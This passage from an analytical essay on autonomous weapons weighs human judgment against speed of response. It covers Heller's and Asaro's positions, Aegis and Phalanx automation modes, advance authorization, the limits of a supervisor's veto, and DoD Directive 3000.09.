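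The table also gives every death equal weight, although mistaken shots may mostly kill civilians, while delay mostly kills the battery's own soldiers. If a government counted each civilian death as two, the best review time with the better machine would rise from zero to 10 seconds. So even people who care only about lives need to agree on how to weigh them, and measuring a missile's speed won't help them do that.

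### Judgment as a way to prevent wrongful deaths

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, he pointed out that a robot doesn't get angry and doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. He also thought designers could build robots to avoid scenario fulfillment, and gave *Vincennes* as an example of it. His point about self-protection is an argument for acting slowly, since an expendable robot can wait and look again, but it doesn't apply to a machine guarding a ship full of people.

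Heller makes the fullest legal case for this view in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (*Harvard National Security Journal*, 2023). He argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions, and that psychologists have shown that no such soldier exists. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the law of war better than people ever have. He argues that states would then have a legal duty to use them, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians.

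Heller accepts that today's machines lack common sense and can't understand people's intentions, but replies that the law often doesn't require this. An attacker may target an enemy soldier in uniform whatever the soldier is thinking, and recognizing a uniform means recognizing an object.

Two political theorists, Schwarz and Renic (2025), answered him in the same journal. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, they traced his evidence of machine accuracy to its sources. One figure, 94.78%, came from a Chinese company whose software sorts photographs of consumer products. Another, nearly 95%, came from a promotional video for a device that finds concealed weapons in places like hotels and shopping malls.

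Even if the first figure held in battle, it would not be reassuring. If a camera were that accurate on both civilians and fighters, then in a crowd of 950 civilians and 50 fighters it would correctly mark about 47 fighters and wrongly mark about 50 civilians as fighters. Heller could answer that people do about as well as the software on the same photographs, so a soldier might do no better with the crowd. But nobody has shown that either would do as well in smoke and against an enemy trying to fool them.

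Schwarz and Renic call the expectation that machines will morally outperform people "an article of faith." They are right about the evidence Heller uses. However, this part of their reply accepts his test and disputes only whether machines pass it, so good enough trials could answer the objection. They don't offer error rates for soldiers and machines under the same conditions either.

Investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether a man was a fighter, so it makes sense to ask who identifies fighters more accurately. Proportionality is harder to score because no instrument measures whether expected civilian harm was excessive. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. A machine could match such commanders more consistently than most officers do, but its testers would still need people's judgments to know what counts as a match. Accuracy can therefore reduce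 the need for human judgment much further in identifying targets than in weighing harm.

### Judgment as something owed to the target

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012) that individuals and states have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless people have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case." Accuracy isn't the main issue for him. He wanted a treaty to establish this duty before such weapons became common.

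Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, seemed less sure. In a 2016 essay that Heller quotes, he wrote that a human should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate. But in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he conceded that if robots could follow the law of war better than people, "there could in fact be an obligation to use them."

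The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine could choose the right target every time and still act wrongly, because it would not be acting for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He kills only lawful targets, the same people a decent soldier would have killed, yet most of us would object to sending him. A machine has no hatred, but it has no good reasons either, and they compare it to a sociopath who follows the rules without caring why they exist. They also doubt that programmers could ever reduce moral judgment to rules.

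Heller replies that the machine carries out rules that people wrote and decides nothing itself, so the reasons that matter are theirs. He also points to weapons that few people have objected to. Since the 1960s, helicopters have dropped the Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact, and the torpedo hunts for any submarine in range without anybody choosing a particular one. Soldiers have long fired at places where they suspect an enemy, to make him move or shoot back. If every target needs its own decision, these practices have always been wrong.

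Schwarz and Renic answer that the systems that worry critics choose among far more kinds of target than a torpedo does, and with more freedom. They also argue that a soldier who fires at a hedge understands what it means to kill whoever is behind it, even if he doesn't know who that is. This seems right, but the person who launches an autonomous weapon may understand it just as well. Much then depends on whether a judgment made earlier, when someone authorizes force in advance, still counts.

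People who accept the requirement also disagree about whether other benefits can outweigh it. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues wrote in a 2018 report, which Heller quotes, that no future improvement in the technology could override it. That strict version rules out the first row of the table, whatever its total. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treat the lack of right reasons as a serious objection that saving enough lives could outweigh. They wrote that reducing civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might well justify using the machines.

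So the claim that nothing could make up for a missing human judgment holds only on the strict version. On the weaker one, speed alone still can't make up for it, but the lives that speed saves might. Heller thinks the strict version can't be rebutted, since one either accepts its premises or doesn't. That may be so, but a person who accepts them should know how many more people would die as a result, and that number grows as machines improve.

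One can also reject a single scale without putting judgment first every time. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have tested whether two options are equal in value by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a defense minister can't decide between a missile defense that allows 30 seconds of review and an automatic one that loses fewer sailors. If the two were equal, saving one more sailor should settle the matter. If he still can't decide, they weren't equal, although neither was better. He could still reject absurd exchanges, such as losing a fleet to give an officer one more second. He would have a range of defensible choices but no exact point of balance.

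### When the machine sets the pace

Perhaps a ten-second review shouldn't count as human judgment, as it does in the table. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz argues that weapons using AI leave a person less and less room to act as a moral agent, even if he has the final say. To take responsibility for a decision, he needs to see himself as responsible, know enough to foresee what might happen, and reach the decision by his own reasoning, without undue pressure.

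She expects each of these conditions to fail at machine speed:

- People who work with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence.
- They often can't see what a recommendation rests on. She cites software that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs.
- They may have no time to step in. Her examples are the Phalanx gun and SeaRAM, a missile system that also defends ships at close range, both of which finish their task in seconds.

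She also fears that officers who rarely make hard decisions will lose the ability to make them.

The first two points fit what happened to the Patriot crews in 2003. Her examples for the third are weaker, because there is usually little to judge when the target is a missile. The problem is worse in target selection, where somebody has chosen the pace. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that a Project Maven operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A commander could restore much of the lost space for judgment by ordering fewer approvals an hour, but nobody would learn from the slower pace why the software had picked a target.

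If Schwarz is right, judgment can't be traded smoothly against speed. Suppose an officer needs at least 20 seconds to understand what he is approving. A 10-second review might still catch some mistakes, but on the requirement view he hasn't judged anything. The shortest review in the table that meets the requirement is then 30 seconds. With the better machine, that review leads to 3.2 more deaths per 100 engagements than no review, eight times the earlier loss. A 10-second review would add deaths from delay without giving the target the judgment that is supposedly owed.

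### What a commander owes his own people

Delay can also kill people. If a missile gets through because an officer was still deciding how to respond, he has failed people he had a duty to protect, whether they were his crew or civilians in the port behind him. Schwarz and Renic complain that enthusiasts make a fetish of speed and use rivalry between great powers to silence critics. They may be right about the politics, but that doesn't reduce a commander's duty to people in the path of a missile.

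Strawser, who helped write the argument about right reasons, had argued in 2010 that it is wrong to order people to take potentially lethal risks that aren't necessary for achieving a good aim. Heller uses this principle against critics who think a soldier may kill only if he risks his own life. The principle can't settle whether to wait for a person's approval, although it seems to count against waiting. Strawser's full statement covers only means that don't violate the demands of justice, and if justice demands a person's judgment, the risk that comes with waiting for it is necessary.

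Many people also think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A captain who shoots down an airliner kills its passengers himself, while an enemy kills the sailors he fails to protect. Suppose he counts each death he causes as *k* deaths he fails to prevent. With C civilians at risk from a mistaken shot and H of his own people at risk if he waits, the earlier threshold for *p*, the probability that the target is hostile, becomes

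p > kC/(kC + H)

In the example of the airliner and the 37 sailors, the threshold rises from 89% to 94% if *k* is 2, and to 99% if it is 10. A captain can't raise *k* without limit, because he would then never fire unless he was certain. He also has a reason to keep it fairly low, because his duty to his crew means he isn't a bystander to their deaths. Neither consideration gives an exact value for *k*.

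### A dilemma or a hard choice

In philosophy, a moral dilemma is a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things, can't do both, and neither duty overrides the other. Whatever the person does, they wrong someone. In a choice that is only hard, at least one option is permissible, although the person may not know which it is and may regret its consequences.

Not everyone believes that dilemmas exist, because two plausible principles together rule them out. One is that if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, he ought to do both. The other is that a person ought to do something only if he can. In a dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but can't do both, so the first principle implies that he ought to do both and the second implies that he has no such duty. Bernard Williams, who took such conflicts seriously, gave up the first principle in a 1965 paper.

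Suppose a captain has 15 seconds to act and no officer can judge the target in that time. If only lives matter, his only duty is to do what he expects to result in the fewest deaths. He may guess wrong, but he faces no dilemma. The weaker version of the requirement doesn't create a dilemma either, since the lives of his crew can outweigh the missing judgment.

On the strict version, whether the captain faces a true dilemma depends on how far his duty to protect his crew extends. A detective who refuses to torture a suspect's child doesn't wrong the hostages he might have saved, because his duty to rescue them never included torturing a child. If the captain's duty likewise covers only permissible means, he can lose his ship without having wronged his crew, though they might find this hard to accept. A true dilemma requires two unconditional duties, and few people in this debate assert both.

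Some of these choices are also avoidable. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that people who believe in dilemmas should arrange their lives to face fewer of them. In the earlier example, a radar aircraft increased the time a ship had to respond to a supersonic sea-skimming missile from 15 seconds to about seven and a half minutes. A government that could have provided the aircraft and didn't is responsible for much of the captain's predicament.

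### A missile at sea and a truck in a town

Suppose such a missile is approaching a ship over open water, and an automatic gun can stop it. People who care only about results will want the gun to fire. Those who think a person must judge every killing have little reason to object, because nobody is aboard the missile. The duty Asaro describes concerns lethal force, and Heyns objected to machines that decide whether to use force against a human being.

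This agreement assumes that the gun is shooting at a missile. Suppose that in 1,000 automatic engagements it once misidentifies a friendly fighter as a missile and kills two people. Requiring approval would prevent those two deaths but let through ten more missiles that kill ten sailors each, or 100 in total. People who care about results would therefore choose automatic fire, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser very likely would too.

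Even the strict version seems to require some weighing when mistakes are possible. Someone who holds it has to say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing people without human judgment violates the duty. If any chance violates it, almost no automatic defense is permissible. If a small enough chance is acceptable, he has to say how small, and he will probably decide that by comparing it with the danger to the ship.

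Now suppose software identifies a truck in a town as a rocket launcher. Its driver may be a soldier or a man delivering pipes, and families are in the houses on both sides. If the truck isn't about to fire, everyone has reason to want a person to check. Waiting does little harm, so the delay column in the table is close to zero. Even with the better machine, a minute's review cuts deaths from mistaken shots from 4 to 0.8. A supporter of Heller could oppose the review only if the reviewers did more harm than good, for example by overruling correct decisions to hold fire.

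The views give different answers when the launcher is about to fire on a base and the machine has proved more accurate than the people. Suppose 100 strikes approved by a person would kill ten bystanders and 100 automatic strikes would kill eight. Anyone who counts only lives will choose the machine, and the danger to the base gives them another reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reasonably still require a person's approval when the difference is two deaths, but would find that harder if the automatic strikes killed only one bystander. Asaro's duty has no exception for either case, so under it officers who can't judge the target in time shouldn't attack the truck, and people at the base may die as a result.

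That disagreement is mostly about future machines, since Heller accepts that present ones lack the understanding this situation requires. But the duty to protect is already at issue in the town. Even with a less accurate machine, a commander could argue that waiting would lead to more deaths at the base than the machine's mistakes would cause in the street. He would then be choosing between his own soldiers and other people's families, a choice he did not face with the missile over open water.

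### What the public accepts

The most recent large survey suggests that many people distinguish between human and machine decisions to kill, but that few reject military AI altogether. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate."

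The fully autonomous system received the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5.) In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, and whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. People who objected on principle were hardly less favorable to military AI as a whole (a standardized association of −0.02, where zero means none). For the fully autonomous system alone, the association was −0.17, which is clear but much smaller than the +0.74 for believing that AI benefits society. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, possibly because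 they feared that rivals would have it, though the researchers say their data can't show whether that is the reason.

Earlier polls found more opposition. In a poll that Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots around the end of 2020, more than three in five people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. About two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line. Some of the difference may be because the campaign wants a ban and its poll asked about autonomous weapons in general, while the 2026 question described a defensive system. In a 2016 survey experiment, Michael Horowitz found that Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops. For many people, the duty to protect seems to outweigh the objection to these weapons.

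Some campaigners think these attitudes have legal weight, because Additional Protocol I refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. But the 2026 survey included no question about how many lives people would give up to keep a person in the decision. It also used the term "enemy units", which could mean drones over the sea or men in a truck, so the results can't show whether the public would treat the two differently.

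## Authorizing force in advance and supervising it afterwards

The last human decision about an attack usually comes some time before the weapon arrives. *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* lists older weapons that guide themselves after launch, from the torpedoes of the First World War to today's Javelin anti-tank missile. A Javelin hits seconds after the decision to fire. Under the main compromise between judgment and speed, that gap grows to minutes, hours or weeks. People decide before the fight what a machine may attack, the machine attacks within those limits, and a supervisor can veto its choices. The first step is pre-authorization, a commander's advance approval for a system to attack specified targets within stated limits of place, time and circumstance.

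### Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Aegis runs the air defenses of American cruisers and destroyers. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it automates the work from detection to kill, and its radar can track more than 100 targets. Its computers follow rules called doctrine. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes these rules as defining how the system responds to what its sensors detect. The system records each object's position, speed, type and probable identity in a track, then compares the track with the doctrine to determine whether to attack.

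The crew control these rules. A US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to a function for entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions. The captain also writes orders for the officers on watch. A Navy training presentation, *Battle Orders*, suggests using these orders to set responses in advance and to define the tactical action officer's latitude to release weapons. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne wrote that operators near a coast, with airliners overhead and complicated rules about when to fire, should manage the system through doctrine they had already set up instead of trying to react to each threat in real time.

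A doctrine statement might allow automatic fire at any unidentified track that comes within 40 km, heads for the ship and flies faster than 500 meters per second. No airliner in service flies that fast, so this statement would not have allowed automatic fire at Iran Air 655. But it also would not apply to a cruise missile flying at 300 meters per second, so the ship needs a second statement for slower objects, perhaps limited to those flying below 100 meters. A friendly jet descending toward an aircraft carrier could meet that description. The people who set these limits are therefore also choosing which innocent aircraft the ship might shoot down.

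In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes four degrees of automation on Aegis. In the first three, the computer does varying amounts of the preparation for a shot, but a person must act before a missile launches. In the fourth, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that fits an active statement unless the crew cancels the engagement or turns a key that disables the launchers.

The Army's Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, usually used against aircraft, and an automatic mode, usually used against ballistic missiles. Commanders above the battery set the rules for firing, and the crew enter the settings. In the automatic mode, the battery fires once its software has classified a track as a threat and a launcher is ready. The crew see a ranked list of targets with the time left to engage each one, and they can order a cease-fire or a hold-fire. A cease-fire stops new launches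 but lets missiles already in flight continue, so it does not protect an aircraft that has already been fired on by mistake. A hold-fire also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if they can.

The Phalanx gun has a range of about a mile and uses much simpler criteria. Its radar picks out objects that are approaching within a certain range of speeds and could hit the ship. It doesn't send an identification query, so it can't distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy missile on the same path. The captain authorizes the automatic mode, and an operator can order the gun to hold its fire, but a subsonic missile covers the last mile in only about five seconds. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit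 the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

A captain can rewrite an Aegis statement when the situation changes, but can't give a Phalanx a way to recognize friends. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that, for autonomous weapons in general, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded the system. ARI therefore wants certification before the government awards the contract. Certification would help, but it can't cover rules that a crew writes later.

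### Limits that a commander can write in advance

A weapon that hunts on land needs more limits than a ship's gun because more kinds of people and objects surround its targets. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it. An order for six of them, sent to find enemy artillery, might read like this:

| Limit | Order | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
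| Target type | Self-propelled guns only | Image recognition |
| Area | 20 km² of farmland, no villages | Navigation, which an enemy can jam |
| Duration | 30 minutes | A clock |
| Number of attacks | At most three | A counter shared by all six, or an allotment for each |
| Civilians | No attack with people or civilian vehicles within 200 m | Image recognition |
| Stopping | Disarm when time runs out, on loss of position, or on recall | A fault detector and, for recall, a radio link |

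Suppose 40 civilian vehicles cross the area in those 30 minutes, and the software mistakes one in 100 for a gun. The commander should expect 0.4 mistaken attacks. Halving both the area and the time would cut this to 0.1, if traffic is spread evenly, but the munitions would probably find only about a quarter as many guns.

The estimate fails if the software has a flaw that testing missed, such as mistaking every combine harvester for a self-propelled gun. The civilian rule might not help, because it depends on the same cameras and perhaps the same software. The clock and the counter would still work, and the counter would limit mistaken attacks to three. A commander who isn't sure how well the software will work should therefore rely most on the limits that don't depend on it.

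A commander who authorizes force in advance also has to decide what the machine must not neglect. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, gives the example of an autonomous vessel that passes a ship in distress. An order that lists only permitted attacks doesn't cover whether the vessel should help if that would reveal its position.

### Whether the earlier judgment still counts

Approving a whole class of targets doesn't obviously satisfy Asaro's duty to judge each use of lethal force. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks an earlier decision can carry moral responsibility if the commander makes it properly. She argues that deliberate moral reasoning can't be sped up, so it has to happen beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they want if they become unable to decide.

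A commander would write an "advance control directive", similar to a patient's advance medical directive, after working with the machine in training and simulation. Trainers would slow down a fast cyber defense or speed up an uneventful underwater patrol so that a person could follow each decision. In medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts more than once. By the same reasoning, a commander has not really decided if his staff gave him only part of the facts.

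Devitt concedes that advance directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have had some success, for instance with dementia patients, but much evidence shows that they make little difference to important outcomes. End-of-life decisions depend on rapidly changing conditions, and few conversations can cover all the possibilities. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that its goals won't change. But a commander's plan can fail even if the machine follows it faithfully, because the enemy will try to create a situation that the plan didn't cover. Devitt's method therefore suits a ship's defense against fast missiles better than a search for fighters in a town.

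The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general test in 2018. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that recognizes and responds to reasons, and that process is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements into conditions for human control of a machine.

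The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. One test is to change a single fact that a decent commander would care about. If a family's car stops beside the artillery and the munition still dives, the system isn't tracking the commander's reasons for sparing civilians. The system here includes people as well as hardware. A Phalanx can't respond to the fact that an aircraft is friendly, but a captain can make up for this by switching off the automatic mode whenever friendly jets are due back. This works only if he knows they are coming, and observers on *Gettysburg* wrongly believed that all of theirs had landed.

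*Tracing* requires that investigators can follow the outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognized their responsibility for its effects. The 2003 Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18 seems to fail this condition because the people involved didn't understand that readying the launchers would make the battery fire.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack at the last moment. A careful approval given the day before can satisfy both, and a last-moment approval may fail both if the officer presses a button after 20 seconds without knowing why the software chose the target. This is a good answer to people who equate human control with a person triggering each attack, but it doesn't answer Asaro, who would still ask who judged the particular attack.

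The conditions are also hard to apply. A designer, a commander and a lawyer may have different reasons, and tracking doesn't settle whose should prevail or how many mistakes are acceptable. Liu and Xu call meaningful human control more of a control philosophy than a specific theory that people can act on.

### How approval goes stale

A commander approves an attack on the basis of facts that may change before it happens. Suppose a drone confirms that no civilians are in the 20 km² of farmland, and civilians enter it on average once in T hours, at random. The chance that at least one has entered t hours after the check is

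P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If T, the average time between entries, is 10 hours, the chance that someone has entered is 4.9% after 30 minutes and 39% after five hours. On a busier road, where someone enters once an hour on average, the chance reaches 39% after 30 minutes.

| Time since the check | One entry in 10 hours | One entry an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 30 minutes | 4.9% | 39% |
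| 5 hours | 39% | 99% |

A commander can set the duration in his order by solving the formula for time. If he will accept a 1% chance that someone has entered, the approval should expire after six minutes in the quiet area and after about 36 seconds by the busier road.

Civilians don't move at random, however. They may stay indoors during shelling and all come out when it stops, or drive to market at the same hour every morning. The formula also gives the chance that someone has entered, which is higher than the chance that someone will be hurt, because the person may have left or be two kilometers from the nearest gun.

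If a drone checks the area every half hour, the chance that someone has arrived unseen since the last check never exceeds 4.9%. The chance that somebody enters at some point during the five hours is still 39%, but the headquarters will usually find out within 30 minutes and can then suspend the attacks.

Other approvals last much longer. A rule that allows a ship to fire at objects faster than any airliner can remain safe for airliners for months, though it may endanger a friendly fighter within the hour. The record that led to the Minab strike had been out of date for years. A single expiry time for every weapon would therefore make little sense.

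### Meaningful human command

Renewing an approval requires a working radio link, which an equally powerful enemy will try to jam. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual idea of human control depends too much on such links and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. They take the title phrase from Devitt but base the concept on mission command, a long-established military practice. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risks, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. They would extend this practice to machines.

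Their example is a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded, unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour will add more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which it can decide alone because this adds only 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour. By the time the commander receives the message and approves, the vehicle is already partway around.

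A good human driver would probably have done the same, and waiting could have killed the patient. But the story is less reassuring if the machine is a weapon. One of the loitering munitions might lose its link and find a gun 150 meters from an occupied farmhouse, closer than the 200-meter limit allows. The commander wants to stop the guns that are shelling his troops, which is a reason to attack. If the munition may relax the limit for that purpose, the limit protects the family only while the radio works, and seeking approval after the attack can't save them.

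A military could avoid this by letting the machine relax its limits on route, speed and fuel, but not the rules about whom to attack. It would also have to decide what happens to an approval when the link fails. If the machine loses its authority to attack, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer. If it gains authority, as the vehicle did, jamming makes it less restrained. The best default is probably to keep the same limits until the approval expires, and to set a short expiry time wherever civilians might appear.

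Responsibility is also hard to assign. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability in the military unit as a whole, with its training, rules and chain of command. They accept that mutual trust, which mission command partly relies on, doesn't carry over to machines, and that nobody may be able to predict what an AI system will do in every situation. They propose to shape its choices with constraints and preferences, and to train commanders alongside it. That may well improve its behavior, but tracing responsibility requires at least one person who understood what the machine could do. A lieutenant who exceeds his orders can explain himself and face a court-martial, but if a machine exceeds them in a way nobody foresaw, there could easily be no particular person in the unit to hold responsible.

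### What a veto is worth

The last part of the compromise is the supervisor who can stop an attack. He prevents a mistake only if he notices it and then acts in time, so the share of mistakes he stops is

S = n × a

where n is the share he notices and a is the share of those that he stops in time. If he notices half of the errors and acts in time on 80% of those, he stops 40%. Out of ten mistaken attacks, six go ahead under the eyes of a human supervisor. To stop 90%, he would need to score about 95% on both.

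The formula also helps to compare possible improvements. A longer delay before firing might raise a from 80% to 95%, which would bring the total to 47.5%. A better display that raised n from 50% to 75% would bring it to 60%, with no added delay. In this example the supervisor mostly lacks information, so a better display helps him more than extra time does.

If the missile has already left, an order to abort must also reach it and work. If that happens 70% of the time, the 40% falls to 28%.

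### Why quiet watches weaken attention

Supervisors tend to notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had volunteers follow a clock hand that moved in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

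People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything apparently stop looking sooner.

The supervisor also learns from experience to trust the machine. If it makes one mistake in 10,000 tracks and he sees 200 tracks on each watch, he will encounter a mistake about once every 50 watches. On the other 49, doubting the machine wastes time, and any shot he blocks is one he should have allowed.

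More reliable machines can therefore make people worse at supervising them, though the two together may still make fewer mistakes. Suppose an older system makes ten mistakes in 1,000 attacks, and its supervisor notices 70% of them and acts in time on 80% of those. On average, 4.4 mistakes get through. A newer system makes only one mistake in 1,000 attacks, but its supervisor notices just 30% of mistakes. If he still acts in time on 80% of those, an average of 0.76 get through. The newer system is much safer, but its supervisor stops only 24% of its mistakes, down from 56%, so it would be misleading to call him the main safeguard.

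Devitt describes a similar effect at both extremes of speed. When a system does almost nothing for long periods, the people watching it lose attention and their sense of agency. When it acts faster than they can follow, they feel powerless, and fear of blame may keep them from intervening even when things seem to be going badly. For slow systems, she suggests sparing operators the uneventful periods and alerting them when something changes. This helps only if the machine detects the change, which it may not do when it is making a mistake.

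John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, concluded in a 2017 CNAS report on Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Because weapons are rare in baggage, airports insert images of fictitious ones into the X-rays of real bags so that screeners find something every shift. An air-defense unit could likewise insert false tracks with deliberate misclassifications and count how many the supervisor catches. This would keep the supervisor alert and provide a measured value for n. The crew would need a reliable way to tell a test from an attack as soon as they responded, because they could lose the ship if they dismissed a real missile as a test.

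### Measures that create time

A government can also give its officers more time to decide, so that it relies less on approvals and vetoes. The most direct way is to detect threats earlier. *Air and Missile Defense* (Grant and Montoya, 2020) describes a Navy network that passes target data from an elevated sensor, such as the radar on an E-2 aircraft, to a ship, which can then fire at a missile still below the ship's horizon. If the ship couldn't fire that early, its crew could watch the missile for longer but not stop it any sooner.

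In 1993, Ousborne proposed putting an infrared sensor high on a ship's mast, which he expected to nearly double the range at which the ship could confirm a small supersonic missile in some environments. If clutter keeps the radar from confirming a missile flying at 850 meters per second until it is 15 km away, an interceptor flying at 1 km per second can't reach it before it comes within 10 km of the ship. If the new sensor confirms the missile at 28 km, the crew has about 11 seconds to decide and can still intercept it 10 km away. Ousborne also expected radar upgrades to cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. A navy could use the seconds saved to give the deciding officer more time.

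Dispersal and hardening reduce the harm that a missile does if it gets through, so a captain has to be more certain before he fires. In the example of the airliner and the 37 sailors, if armor, fire-fighting equipment and better compartments cut the expected loss to ten sailors, the certainty he needs rises from 89% to 97%, and he can hold his fire for longer while somebody checks. An air base gets a similar benefit from concrete shelters, or from spreading its aircraft over several airfields. But each airfield then needs its own fuel, communications and defenses, and a small crew at a remote one may depend on automatic fire more than a large base would.

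A defender can also begin with a reversible response, such as sending a radio warning, turning the ship, jamming the missile's radar or launching decoys. If the approaching object is an airliner, decoys will probably not harm it, though jamming could interfere with its instruments. Software can start most of these responses without approval if someone has coordinated them with the guns. Ousborne wanted rules to keep decoys and weapons from interfering with each other, as they did when chaff drew fire onto the *Missouri*.

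Starting with decoys means giving up an early shot, and Bath's formula for layered defense gives a rough idea of the cost. If each of L layers stops a missile with probability k, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all N missiles in a raid is

[1 − (1 − k)^L]^N

Three layers of interceptors that each work 70% of the time have a 97.3% chance of stopping a single missile. If the captain replaces the first layer with decoys that work half the time, the chance falls to 95.5%. For one doubtful track, he loses less than two percentage points of protection and gains the time in which he would otherwise have fired his first interceptor. Against five missiles at once, the same change lowers the chance of stopping them all from 87% to 79%, and he would have good reason to fire at the first opportunity.

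## Different rules for fast defense and deliberate attack

A captain who launches decoys at one doubtful track but lets the ship fire automatically at a raid is using different rules for different dangers. A government can make this a policy by letting the human role depend on the target, the people in danger and the time available. A machine may fire at an incoming missile by itself, for example, while a person has to decide whether to fire at a truck in a town. American policy, the Red Cross's position and the drafts under discussion at the United Nations all include some version of this compromise, but they differ on when a machine may fire by itself.

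### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed official version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy.

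The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Horowitz's munition, which dives on the first Russian tank it recognizes, is therefore autonomous. A missile that homes in on radars can still count as semi-autonomous if its crew choose a radar and fire the missile so that it will probably find only that one.

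An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. They have to verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions;
- its design takes account of the danger to people and things that aren't targets;
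- the military has tested it against realistic enemy countermeasures, or has plans to;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

If the software, the targets or the surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

The officials approve types of weapons, not individual attacks. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Under separate rules on the use of force, based on the law of war, a person remains responsible for each use.

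The directive also allows for some mistakes. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Asaro's strict duty rules out this kind of weighing. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

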